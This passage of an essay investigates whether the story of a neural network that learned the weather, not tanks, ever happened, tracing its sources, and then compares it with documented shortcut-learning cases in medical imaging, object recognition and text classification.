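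That prototype would have to pass a test on samples its designers had not used. It would have to detect 59 targets in a row, because a machine that detects only 95% of targets has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, of doing so. A run of 59 therefore gives 95% confidence that the machine detects more than 95% of targets. By the same reasoning, it would have to process about 300 target-free frames without a false alarm. The 50 held-out tanks in Yudkowsky's telling would have been nine too few for this test.

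As in the story, though, the machine could pass the test even if all 59 tanks were photographed on the same cloudy afternoon. The authors insisted on real imagery and separate test samples, but didn't specify how many days, places or seasons the samples should come from.

### The tests of 1966

The machine whose training most resembles the story's belonged to a different project, described in the *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (29 April 1966). The contractor's name is missing from the released copy. The sponsor had supplied a CONFLEX I, but its disc memory failed, so the contractor wrote programs to simulate the machine on two ordinary computers. The Air Force and the Army provided photographs, most of them of civilian subjects such as bridges and roads, but some showed tanks.

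A scanner moved a narrow line across each picture at many angles, producing a signal that rose and fell with the light passing through the film. In the version the engineers called time-domain, ten filters compared short stretches of this signal with ten fixed patterns. Each filter counted how often the match was close enough. The program turned each count into 100 values of +1 or −1, with higher counts producing more +1s, so the learning stage received 1,000 inputs.

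All 1,000 weights started at zero, and the program classified each training picture by the sign of its weighted sum. If the sign was wrong, or the sum was too close to zero for a confident answer, the program moved every weight one step in the direction that corrected the error. It continued through the pictures until it classified all of them correctly.

The filters made overall brightness an unlikely cue. They used a form of the ordinary statistical correlation, which compares a stretch of signal x₁, …, xₙ with a pattern p₁, …, pₙ as follows:

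r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²].

Here x̄ and p̄ are averages. Subtracting x̄ removes any constant brightness, and the division removes any constant factor, so a picture taken in half the light would give the same r. This makes the correlation safer than the Laplacian, whose value in the table fell from 160 to 80. A formula of this kind can't remove shadows, though, because they change the shape of the signal.

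The engineers ran two kinds of experiment. In "memorisation" experiments, they tested the program on rotated or shifted versions of the pictures it had learned from. In "generalisation" experiments, they used different pictures of the same classes, which made these held-out tests. Most were memorisation experiments, the easier kind, because the contract's main question was whether rotation and shifting affected the error rate.

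To answer it they used the chi-square statistic

X² = Σ (fᵢ − nᵢp)² / (nᵢpq),

where nᵢ is the number of pictures tested at the i-th rotation, fᵢ the number the program got right, p its overall rate of success and q its rate of error. A large X² means that accuracy depends on the rotation. This was a sensible test for the question, but it would have favoured a light meter. Turning a photograph does not change how bright it is on average, so a machine that measured only brightness would have been almost perfectly steady.

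In the time-domain generalisation test, the program classified 88.9% of the tank pictures and 61.4% of the backgrounds correctly. This is better than chance, since a program that answered "tank" at random 88.9% of the time would classify only 11.1% of the backgrounds correctly. But these figures would not have satisfied Philco. If 10 frames in 1,000 contained a tank, a screener with these rates would find about nine of them and also flag about 382 of the 990 empty frames, so interpreters would still have to check nearly 400.

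The modest scores are also evidence against the story having happened here. If a condition such as the weather had completely separated the two classes, and the difference had survived the filters, the program should have classified nearly every picture correctly. A partial confound is still possible. The engineers' four criteria for choosing pictures covered things like the target's size and the clarity of its outline, but none required similar lighting in the two classes. The backgrounds also included snow-covered ground, which may well have looked different from the ground around the tanks.

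The engineers mention in passing that some of the target pictures also included opaque edges and "auxiliary information" that had nothing to do with the target. An opaque edge produces a sharp change in the scanner's signal, which the correlation would preserve. If such edges were more common in pictures of tanks than in pictures of backgrounds, the program could have used them to tell the two apart. The engineers do not compare how often the edges appeared in each class.

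They knew that their evidence was incomplete. They related the program's performance only to the subject of each picture, and wrote that the effects of the subject's surroundings, its level of detail and other properties of the image "will all have to be verified". They thought an extensive study of the images was unwarranted at that stage, but recommended one for any future programme.

An appendix on the field as a whole is more critical. It says that companies chose test photographs to suit their own devices, "since good results promote any program". The *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* calls instead for a shared library of images covering different seasons and qualities of film, and its main text calls for several hundred examples of each of several hundred kinds of target. A company could not have chosen the library's photographs to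 suit its own machine, but to prevent a mistake like the one in the story, the library would also have needed photographs of each kind of target, and of empty ground, in every season and on every kind of film.

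## Did the story happen?

Neither Philco's papers nor the 1966 report describes a network that turned out to have learned the weather. Most people who have looked for the story's source started with the printed versions and followed the citations back.

In 2011, users of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and the risks of AI, tried to find the story's source in a discussion titled *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. The user who started it had once come across the source online but could no longer find it. Another suggested a set of military data from Fort Carson, a US Army base, but researchers had gathered it in November 1993, a year after Dreyfus and Dreyfus published the story. Somebody else found a paper that credited the textbook *Building Neural Networks*. A reader who checked the book found a passage on picking out tanks in radar images, which didn't seem to be a version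 of the story. Nobody in the discussion found a version from before 1992.

Jeff Kaufman could not trace the story to an original source when he wrote *Detecting Tanks* in 2015. Gwern Branwen, who compiled *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, originally hoped to give Eliezer Yudkowsky a proper source to cite. He and several others searched for more than five years and found only secondary sources citing each other.

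Branwen argues that the citations for a true story usually lead back to some obscure document, even if it differs greatly from the popular version. People say, for example, that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. In their proposal, the organisers actually wrote that ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems in two months. The citations for the tank story, however, stop at Dreyfus or at a half-remembered television programme.

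The absence of contracts and reports counts more heavily against the fuller versions of the story, such as Yudkowsky's and Fraser's, than against a small mishap in one laboratory. In the fuller versions, the Pentagon tests a finished system and sends it back. That would normally produce such documents, and similar ones survive for other machines of the 1960s. Few teams publish embarrassing failures, so a small one could have left nothing to cite.

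Branwen also checked *What Computers Can't Do*, the 1972 book that Dreyfus revised in 1992, and found no mention of tanks. Dreyfus was already attacking AI researchers' claims in 1972, so a notorious military failure could have helped his case. He probably hadn't heard of one, although he may have had no place for it.

### Missing witnesses and conflicting details

Kaufman gave three reasons for thinking someone made the story up. The earliest sources he found already called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, even though he believed the events could only have happened five to ten years earlier. The story lets listeners feel superior to the experts of the day, which made him suspicious, because they were experts. And many people would have worked on such a project, yet none had come forward to correct the story.

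In October 2017 he added a note admitting that his dating had been wrong. A commenter had pointed him to Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper, which he thought might be the source. The correction weakens two of his reasons, because thirty years is long enough for a real event to become a legend and for many of the people involved to retire or die.

Their silence is stronger evidence against the story the more likely each of them was to speak. Suppose 20 people knew of the failure, and each had a 10% chance of ever describing it somewhere Kaufman or Branwen would find it. The probability that all 20 stayed silent would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so their silence would be fair evidence against the story. If each had only a 2% chance, the probability would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and their silence would be weak evidence. Secrecy could easily make each person's chance of speaking that low. The Army classified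 Philco's final reports, and an order like that affects a whole team at once.

Branwen puts more weight on the contradictions between versions, which differ in almost every detail, including whether the camera was on the ground, in an aircraft or on a satellite. He adds that the story has most of the usual marks of an urban legend. It has a moral and a comic ending, it involves a respected institution, people pass it on by word of mouth from unnamed sources, and even those who are sure it is false repeat it.

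A true story can pick up these features too. The Dartmouth workshop took place, but people still misreported what its organisers had promised. The contradictions prove that most of the versions are wrong in some detail, but a real event could still be behind them. The lack of names is stronger evidence against the story. None of the tellings in Branwen's collection includes the name of anyone who worked on the system, and tellers who invent the weather or the number of photographs might still be expected to keep the name of a laboratory or a researcher if they ever had one.

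### Fredkin's question

One person, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, claimed to have been present when the story began. His company worked on digital imaging in the early 1960s, often for military customers. In a February 2013 email to Yudkowsky, he wrote that the tank story "comes from me". The email appears in the LessWrong discussion *Machine learning and unintended consequences*.

Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which a speaker explained how to train a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

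The email contains no claim that anybody tested this. It mentions one picture with tanks and one without, which may have been the speaker's slides. If the researchers had trained the network on many more photographs, Fredkin could not have known from those two whether the light differed in the same way across the whole set. After fifty years, his memory may well include details from versions he had heard or read since.

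Fredkin does not mention anyone confirming his suspicion, and Branwen infers that nobody did, since a man so well connected in a small field would have heard. This inference is weak. Branwen also believes that the Army soon classified the research, and secrecy could have kept a confirmation from Fredkin.

### Minsky's two cases

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* transcribes a talk recorded in January 2011 in which Marvin Minsky told two stories of this kind. In one, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron on musical scores to distinguish Bach's chorales from those by students at the local conservatory. Looking through the pages, Minsky noticed that one set had single whole notes in a bottom corner (he says first the left, then the right), while the other, he thought, usually had four quarter notes. He told his friend, who went through the data and replied that Minsky had guessed right.

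This is much better evidence than any version of the tank story, because Minsky says he found the cue himself, but it is still incomplete. By Minsky's account, the friend checked the scores, which could show that the corner separated the two sets but not that the perceptron relied on it. To show that, he would have had to cover the corner and run the scores again.

Minsky then says a similar thing happened at an American research institution. A perceptron learned to separate pictures of a forest with camouflaged tanks from pictures without them, and got every one right. A few hours later the researchers discovered, to their embarrassment, that somebody had developed the two rolls of film differently. One set was slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total amount of light. Minsky gives no names or dates and doesn't explain how he knows.

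Minsky is the only person active in the field at the time whose account has the researchers confirming the fault. His version is also easier to believe than the Pentagon one, since it involves no field trial and the researchers find the mistake themselves on the same day. But Minsky was speaking nearly twenty years after the Dreyfuses published the story. He may have known of a real case, or he may have been repeating a version of Fredkin's objection that was being told as fact by the time he heard it.

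Tom White recalled in 2017 that Minsky had told a version of the story in classes at MIT about twenty years earlier, and that the results were apparently "classified". Kanal says Philco's results were classified too. This is only weak evidence of a connection, because Kanal had already mentioned that detail in a book several years before those classes.

### Does the trail lead to Philco?

Branwen combines these pieces into a history of the story. Kanal and Randall present their early work at a meeting some time between 1960 and 1963, and Fredkin asks his question, which nobody in the room can answer. People who were there repeat it as a good example of careless method, and in time people describe the possible flaw as one that actually occurred. The Army classifies the research and the team moves on to other work, so nobody contradicts the rumour. Later tellers add the missing details, such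 as why the light differed and how the researchers found out. One of these versions reaches Dreyfus, whose book spreads it around the world.

The later steps are easy to believe, because some printed versions dropped doubts that appeared in earlier ones, and a question could become a statement in the same way. The connection between Fredkin and Philco is less certain, because Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the organisation.

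| | Fredkin's meeting | Minsky's tank case | Philco's project | Dreyfus and Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | "Random net" | Perceptron | Two-level classifier | Network from early perceptron days |
| Scene | Same field with and without tanks | Forest with and without tanks | Ground seen from the air | Same woods with and without tanks |
| Light | Tanks in sunshine | One set slightly darker | Apparently similar throughout | Tanks in sunshine |
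| Who noticed a difference | A listener, at once | The researchers, within hours | Nobody, as far as is known | Someone, after new pictures failed |
| Did anyone confirm the fault? | Not according to Fredkin | Yes, according to Minsky | No record of a fault | Yes, in the story |

"Random net" is a poor description of Philco's machine. It suits Rosenblatt's perceptron better, because Rosenblatt connected the photocells to the next layer at random. Philco's engineers gave each first-level unit a fixed part of the picture and calculated its weights. Kanal recalled that they used statistical methods at every level, whereas Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, describes an output unit that learned by the perceptron's method of repeated correction. On either account, nothing in the design was random, though Fredkin may have been using the term loosely.

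The dates raise another difficulty. Branwen wonders whether Fredkin's question prompted the 1964 experiments, in which the engineers reduced each picture to two values. But Philco's 1962 report already noted that the Laplacian removes absolute brightness, so a Philco speaker who heard the question after that would have had a good answer. The reconstruction is most plausible if the meeting took place earlier, before the team had settled on its preprocessing.

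Fredkin could also have been listening to somebody else. Other groups were working on trainable machines in those years, including the two in the CIA memorandum and the contractor of 1966. Branwen thinks another project is unlikely because it should have left reports or later work, and because tanks were not a major subject of early network research. However, a preliminary experiment might have been described in a talk without leading to any reports or later work.

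The search for other projects has turned up at least one lead that could not be traced to a document. In a 2018 book, Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and network researcher, reports a talk by Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University. According to Sejnowski, Kanade had shown for his 1974 dissertation that his program could find a tank in one image but had great difficulty when the tank's position and the lighting changed. Unlike the tank story, this account includes a researcher's name and a date, but when Liu looked up the dissertation, he found only face recognition. Kanade's list of publications didn't seem to include any work on tanks either, so Liu calls the report unconfirmed.

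Branwen argues that the researchers behind the story could not have made the mistake, because they had prepared their data properly. That applies to Philco's engineers, but the story may be about a different project. If the speaker in Los Angeles fed raw brightness into a perceptron, Fredkin's objection may have been correct.

The closest match in the table is between Fredkin and the Dreyfuses. Both describe one place photographed with and without tanks, and both put the tanks in sunshine, as the early printed versions generally do. One would expect this match if the story grew out of Fredkin's remark, but also if Fredkin, writing two decades after Dreyfus's book appeared, remembered his own question in the book's terms. A programme or notes from the Los Angeles meeting might show which explanation is right.

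### Unproven or disproved?

Branwen's wording varies between "probably never happened" and "definitely not real as usually told". The evidence supports the weaker claim, "probably". Nobody has shown that the story is false, which would require identifying the project behind it and finding that its photographs or results ruled out the fault. Philco is the best candidate so far, but its connection with the story is conjecture, and the Army classified the most relevant reports.

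Some parts of the story are better supported than others. Somebody very likely objected, at a talk in the early 1960s, that a network might be responding to brightness. Fredkin says he raised this objection, and he claims no more than that. A research group may also have caught its own perceptron measuring the light in pictures of tanks. Minsky says this happened, and nothing in the record rules it out, but nobody has found a second witness or a document to confirm it. The only evidence for the complete story, with its 200 photographs, perfect test and return from the Pentagon, is that people have repeated it.

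Kaufman's suggestion that somebody invented the story as a teaching example is also unproven. If Branwen is broadly right, a sensible question and a few careless retellings could have produced the story without anyone inventing it.

### An incident without an event

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms in which AI systems allegedly played a part, includes the story as *Incident 29*, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The description begins by calling the story potentially apocryphal, but other fields list the United States government as the alleged developer and deployer of the system and as the party it harmed. An automatic classification places the case under AI "pursuing its own goals", although the network in the story only detected differences in brightness.

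The database dates the incident to 20 September 2011, when Thom Blake, whom Branwen quotes, wrote that the story was probably apocryphal and that he had been unable to track it down. No version of the story takes place on that date. The database attaches three reports to the entry: Branwen's essay, which argues that the event probably never happened, a report about a simulation of food and water supplies on a space mission, and the editors' own list of entries to reclassify.

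That list dates from 2022, when the editors changed their rules. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, defined an incident as an alleged harm or near harm and an issue as an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The editors moved several entries from one category to the other (AI Incident Database, 2022). They said the tank story might be apocryphal, but named it only as a candidate for a later move. It still has its incident number.

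The story is not an issue in the AI Incident Database's sense, because it concerns a harm that is supposed to have happened already. It would also be hard to classify as an incident today. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask what happened, to whom, in what setting and when. They also say that the database records public allegations and does not judge every factual claim. The entry is therefore legitimate as a record of what people have alleged, but anyone who counts the database's incidents to measure how often AI systems fail should leave it out.

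### Should people go on telling it?

Fraser wrote that the story's truth "doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the main problem with neural networks perfectly. Branwen thinks people should stop telling it. He says that discussion of AI already relies too much on fiction and that the field needs higher standards of evidence. Students also can't learn from a myth how common or serious dataset bias is, and people who build tools to find such faults need real ones to test them on. He also worries that the story breeds complacency by making networks look like toys that fail in obvious, funny ways, which a person can diagnose by looking at the photographs again.

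Several users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, defended the story in an October 2017 discussion of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. One called it a pithy, funny example of bad data producing bad results, and said that listeners who drew wrong conclusions about networks had only themselves to blame. Another valued it for raising questions that beginners tend to skip, such as what a network actually learns from their training set. A third said that teachers could add stories about other kinds of failure without giving this one up. But another user asked why anyone should tell a juicy story about a failure nobody had reported when they could talk about observed ones.

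Somebody also objected that Branwen's alternative examples include an anecdote from Hacker News itself, about a program that evolved a way of cheating. Someone replied that the commenter was describing his own work, whereas people who tell the tank story always say it happened to someone else. That standard is reasonable, and it allows the use of Minsky's chorale anecdote, with a note about what his friend checked, but not his tank anecdote.

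Fraser is right that the story need not be true if it only explains how the fault could arise, since the reasoning holds whether or not anyone took the photographs. But he also uses it to argue that nobody can understand a large network, and his evidence is that for a long time nobody could work out why this one had failed. That argument depends on the claim being true. In Minsky's version, the researchers worked it out in a few hours. If tellers made up both delays, neither shows how hard such a fault is to find.

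One participant in the Hacker News discussion had heard the story from a professor who believed it, and had believed it himself until that day. As a compromise, he proposed presenting it as a parable until somebody finds a reliable source. AI Futures' *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* does almost this. It retells the story, calls it an urban legend and credits Branwen with showing that every search for a source has failed. It also says that examples of the story appear as early as the 1960s, but the earliest printed version in Branwen's collection is from 1992, and his evidence about the 1960s consists of later recollections and of research papers in which no network learns the weather.

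## Which documented failures match the story?

Teachers who want to stop using the tank story need a real case to replace it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists eleven candidates, but notes that ordinary held-out tests caught most of them. In the tank story, the held-out test did not reveal the problem, so those cases arguably don't match it.

A real failure matches the story if it meets four conditions:

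- Nobody set out to build a system that would fail.
- The system passed a held-out test, which gave people a reason to trust it.
- Somebody identified the learned criterion, ideally by changing the suspected cue and seeing the output change.
- The people who did the work reported the failure themselves.

The tank story lacks only a report from the people who did the work.

Many of the best-documented cases come from medicine, where researchers usually measure a network by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

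### Which hospital took the X-ray?

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They trained a neural network with a published design on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept the X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana for an external test.

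The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The likely reason was that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the team's labelling method also counted pneumonia more liberally there.

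Giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, works well on such data. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Because this rule gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of these two shares, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried the rule on the test set and measured 0.861.

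The rule can't distinguish between patients within a single hospital, because it gives them all the same score. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, no better than in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 AUC therefore came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's.

Mount Sinai's patients might still have had more visible disease, which would be a legitimate reason for higher scores. To rule this out, the researchers drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied. They trained a new network on each group.

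| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, held-out test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the network did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on the held-out test. As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. The Indiana figures are rough because they include only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, but the gap between the two tests was statistically significant in all four groups with unequal rates.

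Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the network hardly needed it. When they divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

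Training on a single hospital's data would not have removed the problem. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

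Retellings have already begun to change this case. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the pneumonia classifier had learned to identify hospitals with near-perfect accuracy, and predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". But it was the separate network that identified hospitals so accurately. The pneumonia classifier could still rank patients fairly well within one hospital, although some of that ability may have come from cues such as the department.

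The study meets all four conditions, and the experiment with the five groups makes it unusually convincing. It differs from the story only in that the researchers went looking for the fault, rather than learning of it after the network was sent back.

### COVID-19 and the worst possible collection

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) that these teams had taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore coincided with the diagnosis every time, just as the weather coincided with the tanks in the story.

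DeGrave and colleagues built networks the same way. Their positive examples were 408 X-rays that others had collected from scientific papers and websites, and their negative examples were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The networks did well on held-out X-rays but lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish pictures, expecting fewer false clues because both infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out pictures from the same collection and badly on the other collection. All the uninfected patients came from one hospital, while the infected ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

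Two other explanations for the drop did not fit the results. Simpler networks had just as large a drop, so the network's complexity did not cause it. The Spanish collection also counted patients as infected if a laboratory test was positive, even if their lungs looked normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 that a radiologist could see.

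To find the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most influenced a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers swapped these markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The network's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, and its odds for the infected patient fell by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these had a larger effect than the markers on the uninfected patient's result, and none did on the infected patient's.

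In another experiment, researchers edited a picture of an uninfected patient to move the shoulders to the top, where infected patients' shoulders tended to be. This multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that an external test can miss a shortcut. Networks could detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back, in the new hospitals as well as the old. If either correlated with the diagnosis in both places, a network could rely on it and still pass the external test. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

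This case comes closest to the 200 photographs, because the confound was total. However, the researchers documented a fault in their own copies of other people's systems. The originals probably had the same fault, since they used similar data and methods, but their makers had not reported it.

Later work on COVID-19 shows why a drop in score is not enough to match a failure to the story. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network on X-rays from one institution and got an AUC of 0.76. On a second set from the same institution, which included patients from up to eleven months later, the AUC was 0.67. A shortcut could explain this, but so could a change in the patients or a lucky choice of test pictures. The researchers divided the first set in 200 different ways to see how much the score varied.

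A steady score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. *Mask of Truth* measured how well networks did on medical images with parts covered. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the scores showed no sign of one in photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect glaucoma.

### Horses, insects and arguments

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection that researchers had been using for years. It contains 9,963 photographs of everyday things such as cars, trains and horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag in the corner that names their source and distinguishes them from the other pictures. Nobody had looked through all the photographs closely enough to notice the tags.

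A classifier trained on this collection recognised horses very well in the held-out pictures, but it relied heavily on the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's output for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its output changed from "car" to "horse". This is better evidence than anyone offers for the tank story, because the researchers changed the cue and kept the subject of the picture the same.

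The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see them.

The classifier in the PASCAL case used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small details of a picture statistically. It was not a neural network, although some people use the case as a warning about neural networks. The researchers also tested a neural network on the same photographs. It responded to the horse and rider, and its output barely changed when they removed the tag.

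But the neural network had its own shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had to fill in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Its output changed strongly when the researchers changed how they filled the borders.

Both cases meet the four conditions, but neither system depended entirely on its cue. Four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, and the older classifier also responded to horses with riders and to the wooden hurdles at riding events. Lapuschkin and colleagues predicted that this classifier would probably miss horses in the real world, but did not run an external test.

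The closest match to the plot of the tank story is a project by the American computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose account appears in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. His team wanted to recognise 54 kinds of insects. They kept the specimens in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by kind, and Dietterich hired students to photograph them. The students worked through one box at a time, so each kind was photographed on its own day or days. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days.

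According to Dietterich, the classifier was "surprisingly good" until a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. He wrote that he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". He recommended randomising even without knowing what the randomisation controls for, which here would have meant photographing the vials in random order.

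Dietterich made this honest mistake in an ordinary project and reported it himself. The order of work caused it, as in the versions of the tank story where the photographer photographs all the tanks first. But Dietterich gives no scores, does not say how he tested the classifier, and mentions no experiment such as removing the bubbles. His account is usable as an attributed anecdote, but it lacks the detail needed to measure anything.

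Shortcuts also occur in text. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao (2019) studied a test of argument comprehension in which the reader sees a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two statements connects them. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, got up to 77% right, three points below people without special training. But certain words, especially "not", appeared more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Niven and Kao added a negated version of each question with the right and wrong answers swapped, so that these words appeared equally often in both. BERT's accuracy fell to chance, a result that Geirhos and colleagues also cite.

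In this case BERT's apparent skill disappeared completely, as the network's did in the tank story. The people who made the test had not planted the cue words. Niven and Kao found them and reported their own experiments. But BERT is very small compared with the language models of 2026, so its failure is evidence about that test and that generation of models.

### Cases that fall short

A recent example is a network that seemed to predict people's diets from knee X-rays. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, published the work in December 2024. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. A small standard network learned to predict which patients avoided refried beans, with an AUC of 0.63, and which avoided beer, with an AUC of 0.73. Dartmouth Health says the predictions have no medical basis.

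The X-rays may have had a statistical link to beer drinking. They came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collected them at several clinical centres. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) showed that a network could identify the centre from these X-rays with over 95% accuracy, and that patients differed significantly between centres. Medical Independent (2025) also mentions differences in X-ray equipment. If people near one centre drink less beer, a network that recognises the centre can predict who avoids beer slightly better than chance.

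The researchers chose beans and beer because a knee X-ray should not reveal either. They wanted to show how easily a network can get a respectable score from confounds, not to build a working detector. They worried more about plausible tasks, where a good score would not make anyone suspicious. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports their warning that the effects of confounds are hard to remove.

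Another popular example is a network that told wolves from husky dogs by the snow in the background. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues described it in 2016, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes their statement that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". They wanted to know whether people would notice the fault after seeing an explanation of the network's output, and almost all did. A 2017 blog post told the story as if the fault had surprised the network's makers.

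It is harder to say whether skin cancer classifiers match the story. According to press reports, a network built by Andre Esteva and colleagues was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure only growths that worry them, so rulers were in fact associated with cancer. Julia Winkler and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in a commercial program, Moleanalyzer-Pro. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious growths with purple ink, and the program gave the same growth a higher probability of cancer after it was marked.

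Branwen argues that neither case is clearly a fault. Doctors won't stop measuring or marking growths that worry them, so the ruler and the ink may be informative in the clinic as well as in the training pictures. Only a field trial that followed patients to a final diagnosis could show whether using these cues does harm. He is right that adding and removing ink can show that the program responds to it but can't show whether this makes the program worse.

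But whether the cue is useful depends on who is using the program. A doctor who wants a second opinion already knows the growth looked suspicious. Suppose 2% of unmarked growths and 20% of marked ones are malignant, so a mark multiplies the odds of cancer by about twelve. If the program raises its score because of the ink, and the doctor takes this as independent evidence, the doctor will multiply the odds by twelve again and raise the estimate from 20% to 75%. If someone photographs a mole at home, without a ruler or a pen, the program could underestimate the risk.

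Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists these drains among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging, and Zech and colleagues had pointed out the risk in 2018. A network that relies on the tube could do well in tests at every hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in patients arriving in the emergency department, who don't have a tube yet. Testing it on similar X-rays from other hospitals would not reveal this, because inserting a drain is normal medical practice.

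In other cases nobody has confirmed the cue. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang (2016) claimed to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They later explained that the criminals' pictures were government identity photographs, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms. A network could easily have used that difference, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports no known direct test of this. The essay also includes a 2017 contest to identify fish, in which a network seemed to solve the problem almost at once and then failed on the organisers' test pictures. The failure probably happened because the boat in a photograph indicated the kind of fish.

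The table applies the four conditions to the main cases.

| Case | Nobody built it to fail | Passed a held-out test | Learned criterion identified | Reported by those who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and hospitals, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by varying disease rates | Yes |
| COVID-19 and X-ray markers, 2020 | Yes, but copied to check others' work | Yes | Yes, by swapping markers | Yes, for the copies |
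| Horses and source tags, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by removing and adding tags | Yes |
| Aeroplanes and blue borders, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing the borders | Yes |
| Arguments and cue words, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by balancing the words | Yes |
| Insects and bubbles | Yes | Probably | By saliency map only | Yes, informally |
| COVID-19 at one institution, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knees, beans and beer, 2024 | No, the task was a demonstration | Yes, with modest scores | In part | Yes |
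| Wolves and snow, 2016 | No | Not the purpose | Yes, planted | Yes |
| Skin cancer and rulers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps useful | Through the press |
| Skin cancer and ink, 2019 | Yes | Not clear | Yes, but perhaps useful | By researchers testing a product |

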